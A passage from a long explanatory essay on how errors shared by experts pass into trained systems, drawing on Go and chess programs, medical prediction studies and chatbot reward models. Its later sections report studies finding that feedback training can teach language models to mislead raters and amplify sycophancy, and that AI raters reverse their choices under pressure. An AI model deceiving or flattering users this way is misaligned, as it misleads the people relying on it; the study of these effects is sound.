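| Go: the usual first moves are good | What professionals still play | Yes | No sign of it | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Chess: the Berlin Defence is slightly bad | Top-level play, AlphaZero | Yes | Yes, mildly | — | Years of play corrected it | — | — |
| Chess: the King's Indian Defence is sound | Engine scores | Yes | No clear sign | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
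| Chess: a knight can hold out against two bishops | Exact solution | Yes | Yes, ignoring the fifty-move rule | — | A century was not enough | Not enough | Only partly |
| Proteins: accurate prediction needs simulated physics | Blind contests | Probably | Apparently | — | — | Enough | Yes |
| Proteins: structures with shifted chains | Sharper experimental data | No | In places | Errors mostly scattered | — | — | — |
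| Proteins: the shape of MsbA | A related protein's structure | Among reviewers | Yes | Other labs' results disagreed | — | Enough | — |
| Mathematics: Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Proof | Yes | Yes | — | One brief attempt failed | Probably enough | Yes |
| Mathematics: the Exponential Time Hypothesis and its strong version | Proof | Yes | Yes | — | Ten years of attempts failed | — | Yes |
| Mathematics: the matrix multiplication exponent is 2 | Proof | Many expected it | Yes | — | — | — | — |
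| Mathematics: the Riemann hypothesis | Proof | Yes | No | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| KataGo: large rings are safe | Lost games | Among similar programs | Yes | Error stayed | Helped partly | Stopped one attack | No |

Nine of the rows describe human errors, and 20 of their 36 test results are missing. Isolation, the most direct test for conformity, has the most gaps. Its only two results for people come from structural biology, and neither is a clean test, because the researchers who avoided a shifted chain usually had sharper data and the biochemists who doubted the MsbA structure had a different kind of evidence. Nobody has run the test for Go, chess openings or mathematics, so the only evidence that experts in those fields were just following each other is indirect, such as Lin's remark that players would have ridiculed an early 3-3 invasion.

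Five of the human cases have a result for hints. In four of them, a working example or a good clue was enough, or probably would have been. This is evidence against a hard cognitive limit, but it doesn't distinguish conformity from search cost, because a hint can remove both obstacles.

The endgame of two bishops against a knight is the exception. The old verdict and the poor play were separate errors, and publishing the exact solution corrected the verdict but not the play.

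KataGo's error looks more like a cognitive limit than most of the human errors do. Similar programs made the same mistake without copying each other, extra search helped only partly, and KataGo couldn't apply what it had learned from one attack to the next.

### When following tradition is sensible

Conformity and cognitive limits do not account for experts who follow tradition because it is the best policy available to them. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, studied 19 week-long contests run by the software company MathWorks. Each contest set a problem that nobody could solve perfectly in the time available. For most of the week, entrants could see the code and score of every earlier entry and were free to copy the code.

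Only about 6% of the 47,967 entries beat the current leader. Most people made small changes to the leading entry ("tweaks"), which rarely changed the score much. Entries that differed greatly from the leader ("leaps") usually scored worse, sometimes far worse. But leaps that took the lead improved the best score by about eleven times as much, on average, as successful tweaks.

The entries became more and more alike over the week because people copied whichever entry had the best score, which was a sensible thing to do. The same thing would have happened if people had preferred whatever was popular, so uniformity alone is weak evidence of conformity.

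The group may still have taken too few risks. There were two or three tweaks for every leap among all entries, but 16 for every leap among those that took the lead, so a tweak was roughly five to eight times as likely to take the lead. Since a successful leap gained about eleven times as much as a successful tweak, the average gain per entry was probably higher for leaps. This estimate is rough because the gains varied enormously, and it ignores how much longer a leap takes to write. An entrant whose leap fails loses days of work, but everyone can copy a successful leap. Tweaking can therefore be the right choice for each entrant even if the group would learn more from more leaps.

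Go professionals had even better reasons to be cautious. Before strong programs appeared, novel moves were worse than familiar ones on average, and players had no scores to show them which were the exceptions. Beheim and colleagues found that professionals aged 14 to 18 relied most on an opening's popularity and least on their own record with it. The balance then shifted toward personal experience, which counted most at about age 27. We would expect this if copying is sensible, because teenagers have little experience to draw on, though they may also just be more impressionable.

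Search cost is also hard to separate from cognitive limits. A program can test an idea by playing millions of games, which would take a person many lifetimes. Whether we call that a search cost or a cognitive limit depends on how much time we suppose the person has.

It is often more useful to ask what would have corrected an error. A few number theorists paid to spend a year looking for a counterexample might have refuted the unit distance conjecture. Settling the endgame with two bishops probably required a computer.

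### Fixation on a familiar solution

Players can also get stuck on an accepted answer when working alone. *Inflexibility of experts*, by Bilalić and colleagues, reports the chess experiment with two possible checkmates, one familiar and one shorter. The effect of the familiar mate depended heavily on skill. All six grandmasters found the shorter mate, while no Candidate Master did. Each drop of 100 rating points divided the odds of finding it by about 3.7.

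Differences in effort don't explain this. Players could take as long as they liked. After seeing the familiar mate, those who found the shorter one had typically searched for only 7 to 10 more seconds, while those who missed it gave up after 8 or 9.

In a second experiment, players looked for the best move in four more ordinary positions. Strong players saw versions with both a familiar good move and a better one, while players about 600 rating points weaker saw versions in which the familiar move no longer worked.

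| Familiar move available | Found the best move | Familiar move removed | Found the best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters and International Masters | 92% | Class A players | 91% |
| Masters | 69% | Class B players | 66% |
| Candidate Masters | 35% | Class C players (about average) | 47% |

When the familiar move was available, strong players performed roughly as if they were rated 600 points lower. Everyone who missed the best move found it after the researchers removed the familiar one, so they had the necessary knowledge.

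The third experiment comes closest to what happened in Go. Twelve specialists in one opening knew a standard plan and knew that it fails when a certain bishop stands one square further back. The researchers gave them a position with the bishop on that square but with a knight on a different square than usual, which made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the seven other players did. Most players thought of the plan and rejected it. Go professionals likewise had a sound reason to reject the full twelve-move invasion, and this may have kept them from considering a shorter version.

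Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet found in *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008) that players keep looking at the familiar solution while they search for a better one. The effect continues after the familiar solution is removed. In a later review, Bilalić and colleagues report that players who had first seen a position with both a familiar mate and a shorter one took 78 seconds to find the shorter mate once the familiar one was gone, while comparable players who had never seen the first position took 37 seconds. Sheridan and Reingold found that experts who chose the better move had gradually stopped looking at the familiar one, while players who chose the familiar move looked at it throughout.

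This resembles an information cascade inside a single mind. The player's first idea influences what they look at next, so a second check adds little to the first. Because the error persists even when the player works alone, it can look like a cognitive limit, even though moving one bishop would remove it.

Fixation may help explain mistakes that generations of top professionals shared, even though the strongest players were the least prone to it, because the difficulty of the better solution also matters. On one easier problem, every expert found the best move and only weaker players got stuck. If an idea is hard enough to find, world champions may get stuck as the Candidate Masters did. Nobody has tested this by removing the familiar option from positions that world champions fail to solve.

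### Hindsight, famous cases and copying

People who know an answer tend to overestimate how easily others could have found it. Bilalić and colleagues showed both mates to twelve strong players and asked how many others would find the shorter one. The players predicted that 86% of International Masters, 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find it, but only 50%, 18% and 0% did. One of the twelve said, "You will have to find a harder problem than this." Based on how success varied with rating in the study, a player with the group's average rating would have had about a 3% chance of finding the shorter mate. The researchers didn't ask for predictions from anyone who hadn't seen the answer, so some of the gap may come from general overconfidence in strong players.

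Hindsight makes the search look easier than it was, so timidity or imitation seems to be the only explanation left. The hint for the unit distance conjecture is the weakest entry in the table because the mathematicians who think a few hints would have been enough had all read the proof. The failed attempts on the strong version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are much more reliable evidence, since Williams described them years before anyone knew the answer. Researchers can also avoid the problem by giving hints to experts who haven't seen the solution.

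The famous cases are also a biased sample, because openings that turned out to be fine rarely get books written about them. Beheim contrasts titles such as *Fuseki Revolution* ("fuseki" means the opening of a Go game) with the game records, which show a brief burst of change after AlphaGo, both in the first two moves and in moves 3 to 5. Japanese players had changed their openings far more in the early twentieth century, without help from machines.

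The cases in the table are a worse guide to how often experts are wrong than studies that didn't select for surprises, such as the systematic search for shifted chains in protein structures.

Selection may also distort the mix of causes. Ideas from machines usually become famous when experts adopt them, and experts can only adopt ideas they understand. KataGo's games may contain many good moves that no human can understand and nobody discusses. Cognitive limits are therefore probably underrepresented in the table.

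Another objection is that Go players may have improved since 2016 only by copying programs. Shin and colleagues found evidence against this. Even when they counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice, they found that players had begun to leave known sequences earlier. And if players did improve only by copying, their old moves were still worse than the ones they copied.

Copying makes it harder to tell why professionals were wrong, because players who copy an answer haven't shown that they understand it. Another problem is that KataGo grades the moves and professionals now study with programs like it, so their grades could rise simply because they have picked up its preferences, including any mistaken ones. Grading the same games with a program that learned differently would help check this.

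## Learning from expert judgments compared with learning from outcomes

A program can learn either from what experts did or judged, or from what happened afterwards. One expert judgment usually contains more information than one outcome, but a program that learns from experts also picks up any error they share.

Suppose Black wins from a certain Go position 60% of the time, while professionals estimate 55% on average. Their individual estimates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A program could average the estimates of $n$ professionals or record the results of $n$ games. Its expected squared error would be

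$$0.05^2+\frac{0.1^2}{n}\ \text{ using estimates, and }\ \frac{0.6\times 0.4}{n}\ \text{ using results.}$$

The professionals' estimates are a better guide than the results when there are fewer than about 92 examples, because a single win or loss provides very little information. Beyond that, the results are better, because averaging more estimates doesn't remove the 5-point error that the professionals share. If they shared no error, their estimates would be the better guide for any number of examples.

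### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The original AlphaGo learned from both expert judgments and outcomes. One neural network learned to predict moves in human games, then improved by playing against itself and adjusting toward moves that led to wins. A second network learned to predict the winners of those self-play games. The version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 used a similar method.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started from random play and knew only the rules. In the announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2017) gave a general reason for doing without human knowledge: it can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

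Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the training. In each position, a search guided by the network runs 1,600 simulations and gives every move $a$ a probability $\pi(a)$. When the game ends, $z$ is 1 if the player whose turn it was in that position won, and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's own move probabilities $p(a)$ and its prediction $v$ of the result to reduce

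$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a),$$

plus a small penalty that discourages overfitting.

To measure the effect of human data, the researchers trained a network with the same architecture on games from KGS, an online Go server. They used nearly the same formula but set $\pi(a)$ to 1 for the move the human played. They then tested the networks on professional games. The last row of the table gives the average squared error in predicting the winner, on a scale where always guessing 50% would score 0.25.

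| | Trained on human games | Self-play, 3 days | Self-play, larger network, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted the professional's move | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play program did, but it ended up the weaker player. It was stronger at first, as we would expect if a small number of expert moves is more informative than a small number of outcomes, but the self-play program overtook it within the first 24 hours of training.

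The paper's figures show that the self-play networks were also better at predicting who would win, although its text states the opposite. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers gave game results only a hundredth of their usual weight when they trained on human games.

The two programs had the same architecture, so the difference in strength most likely came from the training signal. But the KGS games were played by amateurs. A network trained on professional games might have played better, so the experiment doesn't show how much professionals' shared errors would limit a program.

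The larger self-play network matched professionals' moves more often than the smaller one did, although it was never trained on their games. Many professional moves were evidently good ones that a program could find without human examples.

### What the match scores show

AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months, by 100 games to 0. This score does not prove that human knowledge held the older program back, though people often cite it as proof, because the programs also had different architectures. When Silver and colleagues trained both architectures on the same self-play games, the new type of network added over 600 rating points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. A player with a 1,200-point lead is expected to win about 999 of 1,000 games. The newer program could therefore have won 100–0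 even if learning from human games had done no harm.

Differences in hardware favoured the older program, which used 48 of Google's specialised chips to AlphaGo Zero's four.

In a second, more informative match, the larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master, which had won 60 online games against professionals, had the same architecture and learning method as Zero, but its training began with human games. It also used features that people had designed, and the two programs may have had different amounts of training, so even this result doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

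Master is also evidence that a program can start from expert moves and still move beyond them. Master played the early 3-3 invasion against professionals, so further training on game results had apparently corrected at least some of what it learned from people.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of human opening theory and then abandoned part of it. Silver and colleagues list five joseki common in professional play that appeared during its training, and they tracked which corner sequence it played most often:

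- After 10 hours it preferred a weak corner move.
- After 47 hours its favourite was a form of the 3-3 invasion that professionals also play.
- Later it switched to a new variation.

AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, although they are among the first things human beginners learn. A joseki (a standard corner sequence) that it stopped playing may still be sound, as may a chess opening that AlphaZero rarely plays.

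### Chess programs that copy human mistakes

DeepMind used human games to make AlphaGo strong. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a family of chess programs meant to reproduce human play, including the mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg adapted the design of Leela, the self-taught engine, and trained the programs to predict moves in games on Lichess. They made nine versions, each from 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, with the bands running from 1100 to 1900.

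The best version of Maia predicted 52.9% of human moves, compared with 46.0% for the best version of Leela and 41.1% for the best version of Stockfish. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting moves that were serious blunders. A lack of data can't explain why Maia makes amateurs' mistakes, because 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength.

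A weakened chess engine doesn't make the same kinds of mistakes as people. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how far ahead Stockfish could look, and every limited version matched the moves of stronger players better than those of weaker ones. Human errors apparently have patterns that a lack of calculation alone doesn't explain. Letting Maia look ahead made its predictions of human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, probably because the search sometimes found flaws in moves that people play anyway.

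Most versions of Maia were best at predicting players slightly stronger than the ones they had learned from. The version trained on players rated 1500–1599, for example, did best on players rated 1700–1799. One possible reason is that Maia picks the most likely move, which filters out individual errors. Suppose 40% of players find the right move in a position and the rest split evenly among six different mistakes. A perfect predictor would play the right move every time. But if the other 60% all made the same mistake, the predictor would make it every time and do worse than the average player.

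Language models can also learn a good deal from demonstrations alone. *ZeroHero* (2026) describes agents with 5, 10 and 50 million parameters that learned three tasks from expert demonstrations. In Crafter, a game with 22 possible achievements, they averaged about 3 achievements with the fewest demonstrations and nearly 9 with the most. At that point the largest model did not do meaningfully better than the smallest, so model size probably did not limit performance. Size mattered more in a shopping task, where the success rate rose from 49.6% for the smallest model to 58.0% for the largest. These results do not show whether the same agents would have learned more from outcomes.

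### Knee pain and radiologists' grades

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis, a common joint disease, from 0 to 4 on knee X-rays. Researchers developed the scale in the 1950s in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report much more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or from something inside the knee that the grade misses.

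In 2021 researchers tested the second explanation by training a neural network on patients' reports of their own pain, using about 25,000 observations of 2,877 patients. They then measured how much of the gap in pain between groups disappeared among 1,295 other patients, first when they compared patients with the same grade and then when they compared patients with the same prediction from the network.

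| Groups compared | Gap in pain, on a 100-point scale | Share explained by radiologists' grade | Share explained by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

The network's only input was the X-ray, so stress could not affect its predictions unless it left some trace in the image. The predictions might instead have relied on signs of a patient's race or weight in the X-ray. But they still carried information about pain after the researchers adjusted for race, income and education, and among patients of similar weight they predicted pain better than the grade did.

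The researchers also trained the same kind of network to predict the radiologists' grades, and its predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in those grades. They did this only to check their method, but a network that copies the grades so closely would presumably leave most of the racial gap unexplained, as the grades do.

The better network still learned partly from expert judgment. During training, it had to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other X-ray features as well as pain, which steered it toward medically relevant parts of the image.

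Radiologists may still have graded the X-rays correctly on the scale, which describes visible damage. The shared error, if there was one, was to treat the grade as a full measure of what in the knee could cause pain.

The network is also far from a complete measure. It accounted for 16% of the variation in pain among patients, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not tell which features it used. Using its predictions to decide who might be eligible for knee surgery would have raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%, but nobody has shown that the additional patients would benefit from surgery.

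The choice of patients mattered as well as the choice of outcome. A network trained without Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while networks trained on diverse sets of the same size explained 4.9 times as much on average.

### Testing for heart attacks

Every patient in the knee study reported their pain, but in an emergency department, the result of a test for a blocked heart artery exists only if a doctor ordered the test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, address this problem using 246,265 visits to a leading American hospital. Doctors ordered a test in only 2.9% of them.

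Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on the tested patients to predict whether a test would lead to treatment, using 16,405 facts about each patient that were available at the start of the visit. Doctors had tested some patients whom the model rated as low-risk, so the researchers could check those ratings against the test results. In the lowest-risk fifth, testing cost about $1.35 million for each year of life it saved, compared with $46,000 in the highest-risk fifth. At a threshold of $150,000 per year of life, 62% of the tests were not worth their cost.

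It is much harder to show that doctors failed to test people they should have tested. Doctors ordered tests for only 38% of the patients in the model's highest-risk group, but they may have had good reasons not to test the rest. For example, they can see how a patient looks, which is information the model doesn't have.

Doctors did have information that the model lacked, so a study that simply trusted the model would have greatly exaggerated their errors. The model's predictions implied that testing the high-risk untested patients would have produced 2,738 positive results, about ten times as many as doctors had found in the same part of the data. For some patients, the researchers could add electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity that doctors had already seen. The predicted risk then fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

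Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used three other kinds of evidence:

- They followed untested patients for 30 days. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of a serious heart problem or death in that time is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among untested patients overall but 15.6% in the group with the highest predicted risk.
- Doctors might have recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail to treat. In that case they would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless. Yet among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG, 4.3% went on to have a serious heart problem or die.
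- Some hospital shifts ordered more tests than others, and which shift a patient met was largely a matter of chance. More testing had no clear effect on patients' health on average. But for the highest-risk patients, arriving during the shifts that tested most lowered the death rate over the next year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third.

Together these are strong evidence that doctors overlooked some high-risk patients, but the number is very uncertain. Depending on the assumptions, the patients doctors should have tested but didn't equal between 16% and almost 100% of the number they did test.

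Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared models that predict doctors' decisions with models that predict test results, much as Silver and colleagues compared networks that predict moves with networks that win. The best model for predicting which patients doctors would test used 49 variables, while the best model for predicting the results used 224. Doctors seem to have used a few good clues and ignored many weak ones that are useful together.

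Doctors also gave too much weight to chest pain, the best-known symptom of a heart attack. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than other patients with the same predicted risk. A model trained to copy doctors' decisions would learn this mistake along with what doctors get right.

The errors also appeared in a national sample of 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients, where about 53% of tests were not worth their cost and doctors again left some high-risk patients untested. The evidence for untested high-risk patients is weaker in this sample because the insurance records behind it contain much less detail. At the original hospital, more experienced doctors matched their tests more closely to patients' risk, which suggests that at least some of the errors can be corrected.

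### What outcome data cannot fix

Outcomes can also reflect expert judgment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted a test as positive if doctors then opened the blocked artery or operated, so their model learned partly from treatment decisions. If doctors treat too many people, the tests look more useful than they are, and the study would understate over-testing. The evidence on untested patients doesn't depend on treatment decisions, but apart from deaths, the hospital's records included later heart problems only if patients returned to the same health system.

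In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, slides for a later talk, Obermeyer and Mullainathan (2023) ask which variable an AI system should predict. A blood test can show that heart muscle has died and an ECG can show a disturbance, but neither is the same as a blocked artery. A model that perfectly predicted either test's result would still repeat that test's errors.

Go is unusual because a program can try any move and see who wins. AlphaGo Zero's training added random variation so that every move had some chance of being tried. Self-play can still miss some kinds of position, as KataGo's trouble with large rings of stones shows, but researchers can set up those positions and play them out. A hospital can't withhold care from patients to see what happens. Comparing patients seen by different shifts is a partial substitute, but it provides no evidence about patients whom no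 shift would test.

Other outcomes arrive late. *Future-as-Label* (2026) notes that outcome rewards have produced strong gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer immediately. It proposes extending them to events such as elections and court decisions by training language models on the results once they are known. This widens the range of usable questions, but training still has to wait for the results. Experts can give their opinions today about a policy's effects over the next twenty years, but the outcome can't be used for training until those years have passed.

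A well-measured, immediate outcome can also be the wrong goal. AlphaGo Zero received the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by fifty, so that reward would be poorly suited to learning to win by as much as possible. A practice opponent that makes human-like mistakes should be trained on human moves, as Maia was, rather than on who wins the game.

In the heart study, the researchers judged whether a test was worth ordering by allowing up to $150,000 for each year of life it saved. Data on patient outcomes can show how many years a test saves, but people have to decide how much to spend to save a year.

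## How errors shared by raters pass into a trained model

A Go program can learn from who won, but many chatbot answers, such as advice, can't be checked against a result. Developers therefore train chatbots partly on raters' preferences.

### What a reward model fits

Reward models usually turn scores into predicted preferences with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If $r(a)$ is the score of answer $a$, the chance that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is $P(a \text{ over } b)=1/(1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))})$.

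In the usual training rule, which Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, sets out, each comparison adds a penalty of $-\log P(\text{chosen over rejected})$, and training adjusts the scores to reduce the total. If many raters compare the same two answers and a share $p$ of them chooses $a$, the total is lowest when

$$r(a)-r(b)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If 90% of raters choose one answer, the reward model scores it 2.2 points higher than the other, whether the answer is correct or the raters chose it because they all believe the same false thing. The model fits the preferences equally well in both cases. More comparisons make the estimate of the gap more precise, but they don't change which answer scores higher.

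### What a bigger panel can fix

Suppose experts choose between two answers, one of them correct, and each expert is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 83.7% of the time, and the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

Now suppose each expert is right 85% of the time on four fifths of the questions and only 10% of the time on the rest, perhaps because they all learned the same outdated rule. Each expert is still right 70% of the time overall, but no panel can do better than 80%.

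| | Independent errors | Errors concentrated in a bad fifth |
|---|---|---|
| One expert is right | 70% | 70% |
| A majority of 5 is right | 83.7% | 78.0% |
| A majority of 25 is right | 98.3% | 80.0% |
| Unanimous verdicts of 5 that are wrong | 1.4% | 25% |

Rater disagreement doesn't reveal the problem. Two experts give the same answer to 82% of the questions in the bad fifth, compared with 74.5% of the others. A developer who threw out the questions that raters disagreed about would therefore lose a larger share of the good questions than of the bad ones.

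A reward model trained on these experts' choices would also be most confident where it is wrong. It would score the wrong answer 2.2 points higher on the questions the experts usually get wrong, but the correct answer only $\ln(0.85/0.15)$, or about 1.7 points, higher on the questions they usually get right.

Developers commonly check a reward model by measuring how well it predicts choices that they held back from training. This check would not catch the shared error, because the same kind of raters made those choices. In this example, a reward model that always scored the correct answer higher would predict only 70% of the held-back choices, while one that had learned the experts' shared error would predict 86% and look much better.

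Researchers often measure shared error by the correlation $\rho$ between two raters' mistakes. If the raters are wrong with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that both are wrong is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Two experts with independent errors would both be wrong on 9% of the questions. With the bad fifth, they are both wrong on 18%, so their errors have a correlation of 0.43.

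A positive correlation between experts' errors doesn't prove that the majority is ever wrong, because some questions are harder than others. If experts were right 85% of the time on half the questions and 55% on the other half, their errors would have a correlation of 0.11, but the majority of a large enough panel would be right on every question. For equally skilled experts who are right 70% of the time overall, the correlation can't exceed 0.29 unless there are questions that most of them get wrong. It reaches 0.29 if they are always right on 40% of the questions and right half the time on the rest.

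### Models that outplay the people they learned from

A model can still perform surprisingly well by combining people's judgments. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained ChessFormer, a 50-million-parameter network, on records of Lichess games. It learned only to predict the next character of the record, without seeing a board or learning from a reward. Three versions learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The researchers estimated each version's rating from 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish.

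The versions trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, higher than any player in their training data. Zhang and colleagues call this "transcendence". It happened only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly the model picks among likely moves.

At temperature 1, the model plays each move about as often as the human players did. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such a model can't beat the best of the experts it learned from, because its average result is the average of theirs. Near temperature 0, it almost always plays the most likely move, as the Maia programs do. This amounts to a vote among the players, which filters out their individual errors.

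Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if weak players move reasonably well most of the time and make different blunders the rest of the time.

Transcendence requires the experts' most popular choices to be better, on average, than those of the best single expert. The version trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stronger players' errors are less varied, and they found that these players chose from a narrower range of moves in common positions. They suggest that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that this isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one.

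A narrower range of moves could also mean that stronger players agree on more of the good ones. Another possible explanation is that the network was too limited, since none of the three versions got much beyond 1500. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a later network that learned only from moves and reached 1837, so 1500 isn't a general limit for this kind of training, though ratings from different tests are only roughly comparable.

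Low temperature makes shared errors more frequent. In the example with the bad fifth, a model that reproduced the experts' choices would be right 70% of the time at temperature 1 and 80% near temperature zero, but its accuracy on the bad fifth would fall from 10% to zero. A model can therefore be more accurate overall than all of the experts it learned from and still repeat their shared errors more often than they do.

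Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. AlphaFold's ability to flag mistakes in its own training data fits the same explanation, because most of those mistakes each affected only one structure.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, separate three ways in which a model can surpass its sources. They tested them by training GPT-2, an early language model, on texts by simulated experts about a fictional world:

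- **Removing noise.** Each expert got 20% of the facts right and had random false beliefs about the others. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, because the false beliefs rarely matched.
- **Selecting the right source.** Here the experts knew different subjects. If people write more about what they know, correct statements can outnumber false ones even when most people are wrong.
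- **Combining knowledge.** One expert may know who a person's employer is and another where that employer is based. A model that learns both facts can work out where the person's employer is based, which neither expert could.

Abreu and colleagues introduce the second way because people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, so a majority vote won't reliably remove them. The second way may work for text on the internet, where lawyers probably write more about law than other people do. It is less likely to work for paid ratings if the developer decides who rates what. Someone who knows no law may then judge as many legal answers as a lawyer does, so the number of votes for an answer is weak evidence of who knew the subject.

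### Choosing the answer with the highest score

Developers use a reward model to change what the main model produces, and the more strongly they optimize for its scores, the more a flaw in those scores matters. The simplest method is "best-of-$N$", in which the main model writes $N$ answers and developers keep the one the reward model scores highest.

Suppose 10% of the main model's answers contain a confident false claim, and the raters liked such claims so much that any answer with one outscores any answer without one. Best-of-16 then picks an answer with such a claim 81% of the time, and best-of-64 does so 99.9% of the time. The average score also rises with the number of answers, so a developer who watches only the score would see steady progress. Training the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely has a similar effect.

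Random errors are much less dangerous than shared ones. If 80% of raters prefer the better answer and someone reverses a random 30% of the labels, 62% of the labels still favour it. Its lead in the reward model shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.5. With enough comparisons, the better answer stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed at random.

Wu tested this on a public dataset of about 160,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of a small reward model by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the small model, and 33% for a larger one. As expected from noise, the reward models became less confident overall but did not make more confident mistakes.

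In the best-of-64 test, a reward model trained on labels, half of which had been reversed, chose answers no better than chance, but the scores it gave its choices kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Rising scores are therefore not evidence that the answers are improving, even when there is no shared error to exploit.

One of Wu's tests resembles shared error more closely than random reversal does. When Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons with the smallest gap between the two answers, the reward signal almost disappeared. Reversing the 30% with the largest gap did much less damage. Real raters are most likely to make the same errors on close or difficult comparisons, so random reversal probably understates the harm from their errors.

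These experiments can't reveal errors that the original raters shared. Wu treats the reward model trained on the original labels as the standard, so any mistake in those labels counts as correct.

Noise can also amplify an error that raters share. Wu found that longer answers tended to get higher scores, and that the correlation rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were randomly reversed. Longer answers may sometimes be better, but if raters overvalue length, noise in their other judgments can make that preference count for more.

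### What raters reward

A rater who can't check an answer has to go by how convincing it is. One earlier study that Wu cites found that language models can learn to mislead people through training on human feedback. This is good evidence of shared error, because a persuasive wrong answer misleads all raters in the same way. Another study Wu cites concluded that the training can amplify sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, when the raters' choices are biased. Users who like agreement with their own opinions share a preference that makes the model worse at correcting any of them, even though they don't share one false belief.

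AI raters also change their judgments under pressure. Wu asked language models to choose the better of two answers, then told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the 13 models with valid results, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. If developers used such models as raters and showed them a user's beliefs, the models would tend to repeat the user's errors. But the first choice may sometimes have been wrong, so changing it isn't always an error.

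Wu also ran a choice blindness experiment, in which people justify a choice they did not make. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of the choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, labelled as their choice, and asked why it was better. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none of theirs.

This shows that people can hold such preferences weakly, and that a fluent justification is poor evidence of a considered choice. It doesn't show that raters share errors, because the answers were swapped after participants had chosen, and nobody swaps answers in ordinary rating work. Participants also agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, which suggests a great deal of individual variation. Still, if people have no firm preference between two answers, small influences that affect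 everyone, such as the wording of the instructions, could decide which one they choose, though Wu did not test this.

Experts can disagree just as badly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to mental health messages on eight aspects, such as empathy and potential harm. Although the psychiatrists had first practised with the scales together for 90 minutes, only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error.

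At that level of agreement, a developer would have to average about 25 psychiatrists to raise the 27% to 90%. The average would be stable but could still be wrong, because a mistake that all the psychiatrists made would count as agreement.

The disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5 on how clear they made the chatbot's limits, because they did not explicitly remind the user that the chatbot was an AI. Another was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Raters also disagreed more on responses about suicide than on those about attention deficit disorder.

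Jafari and colleagues argue that these are different clinical philosophies and that averaging them produces a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds. Without a reference, we can't tell which ratings were errors. The study does show that differences between individual experts can be far larger than anything they have in common. Developers could remove part of the problem by using comparisons instead of ratings, because a psychiatrist who marks everything harshly can still rank two responses the same way as a lenient one.

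### Errors that AI systems share with each other

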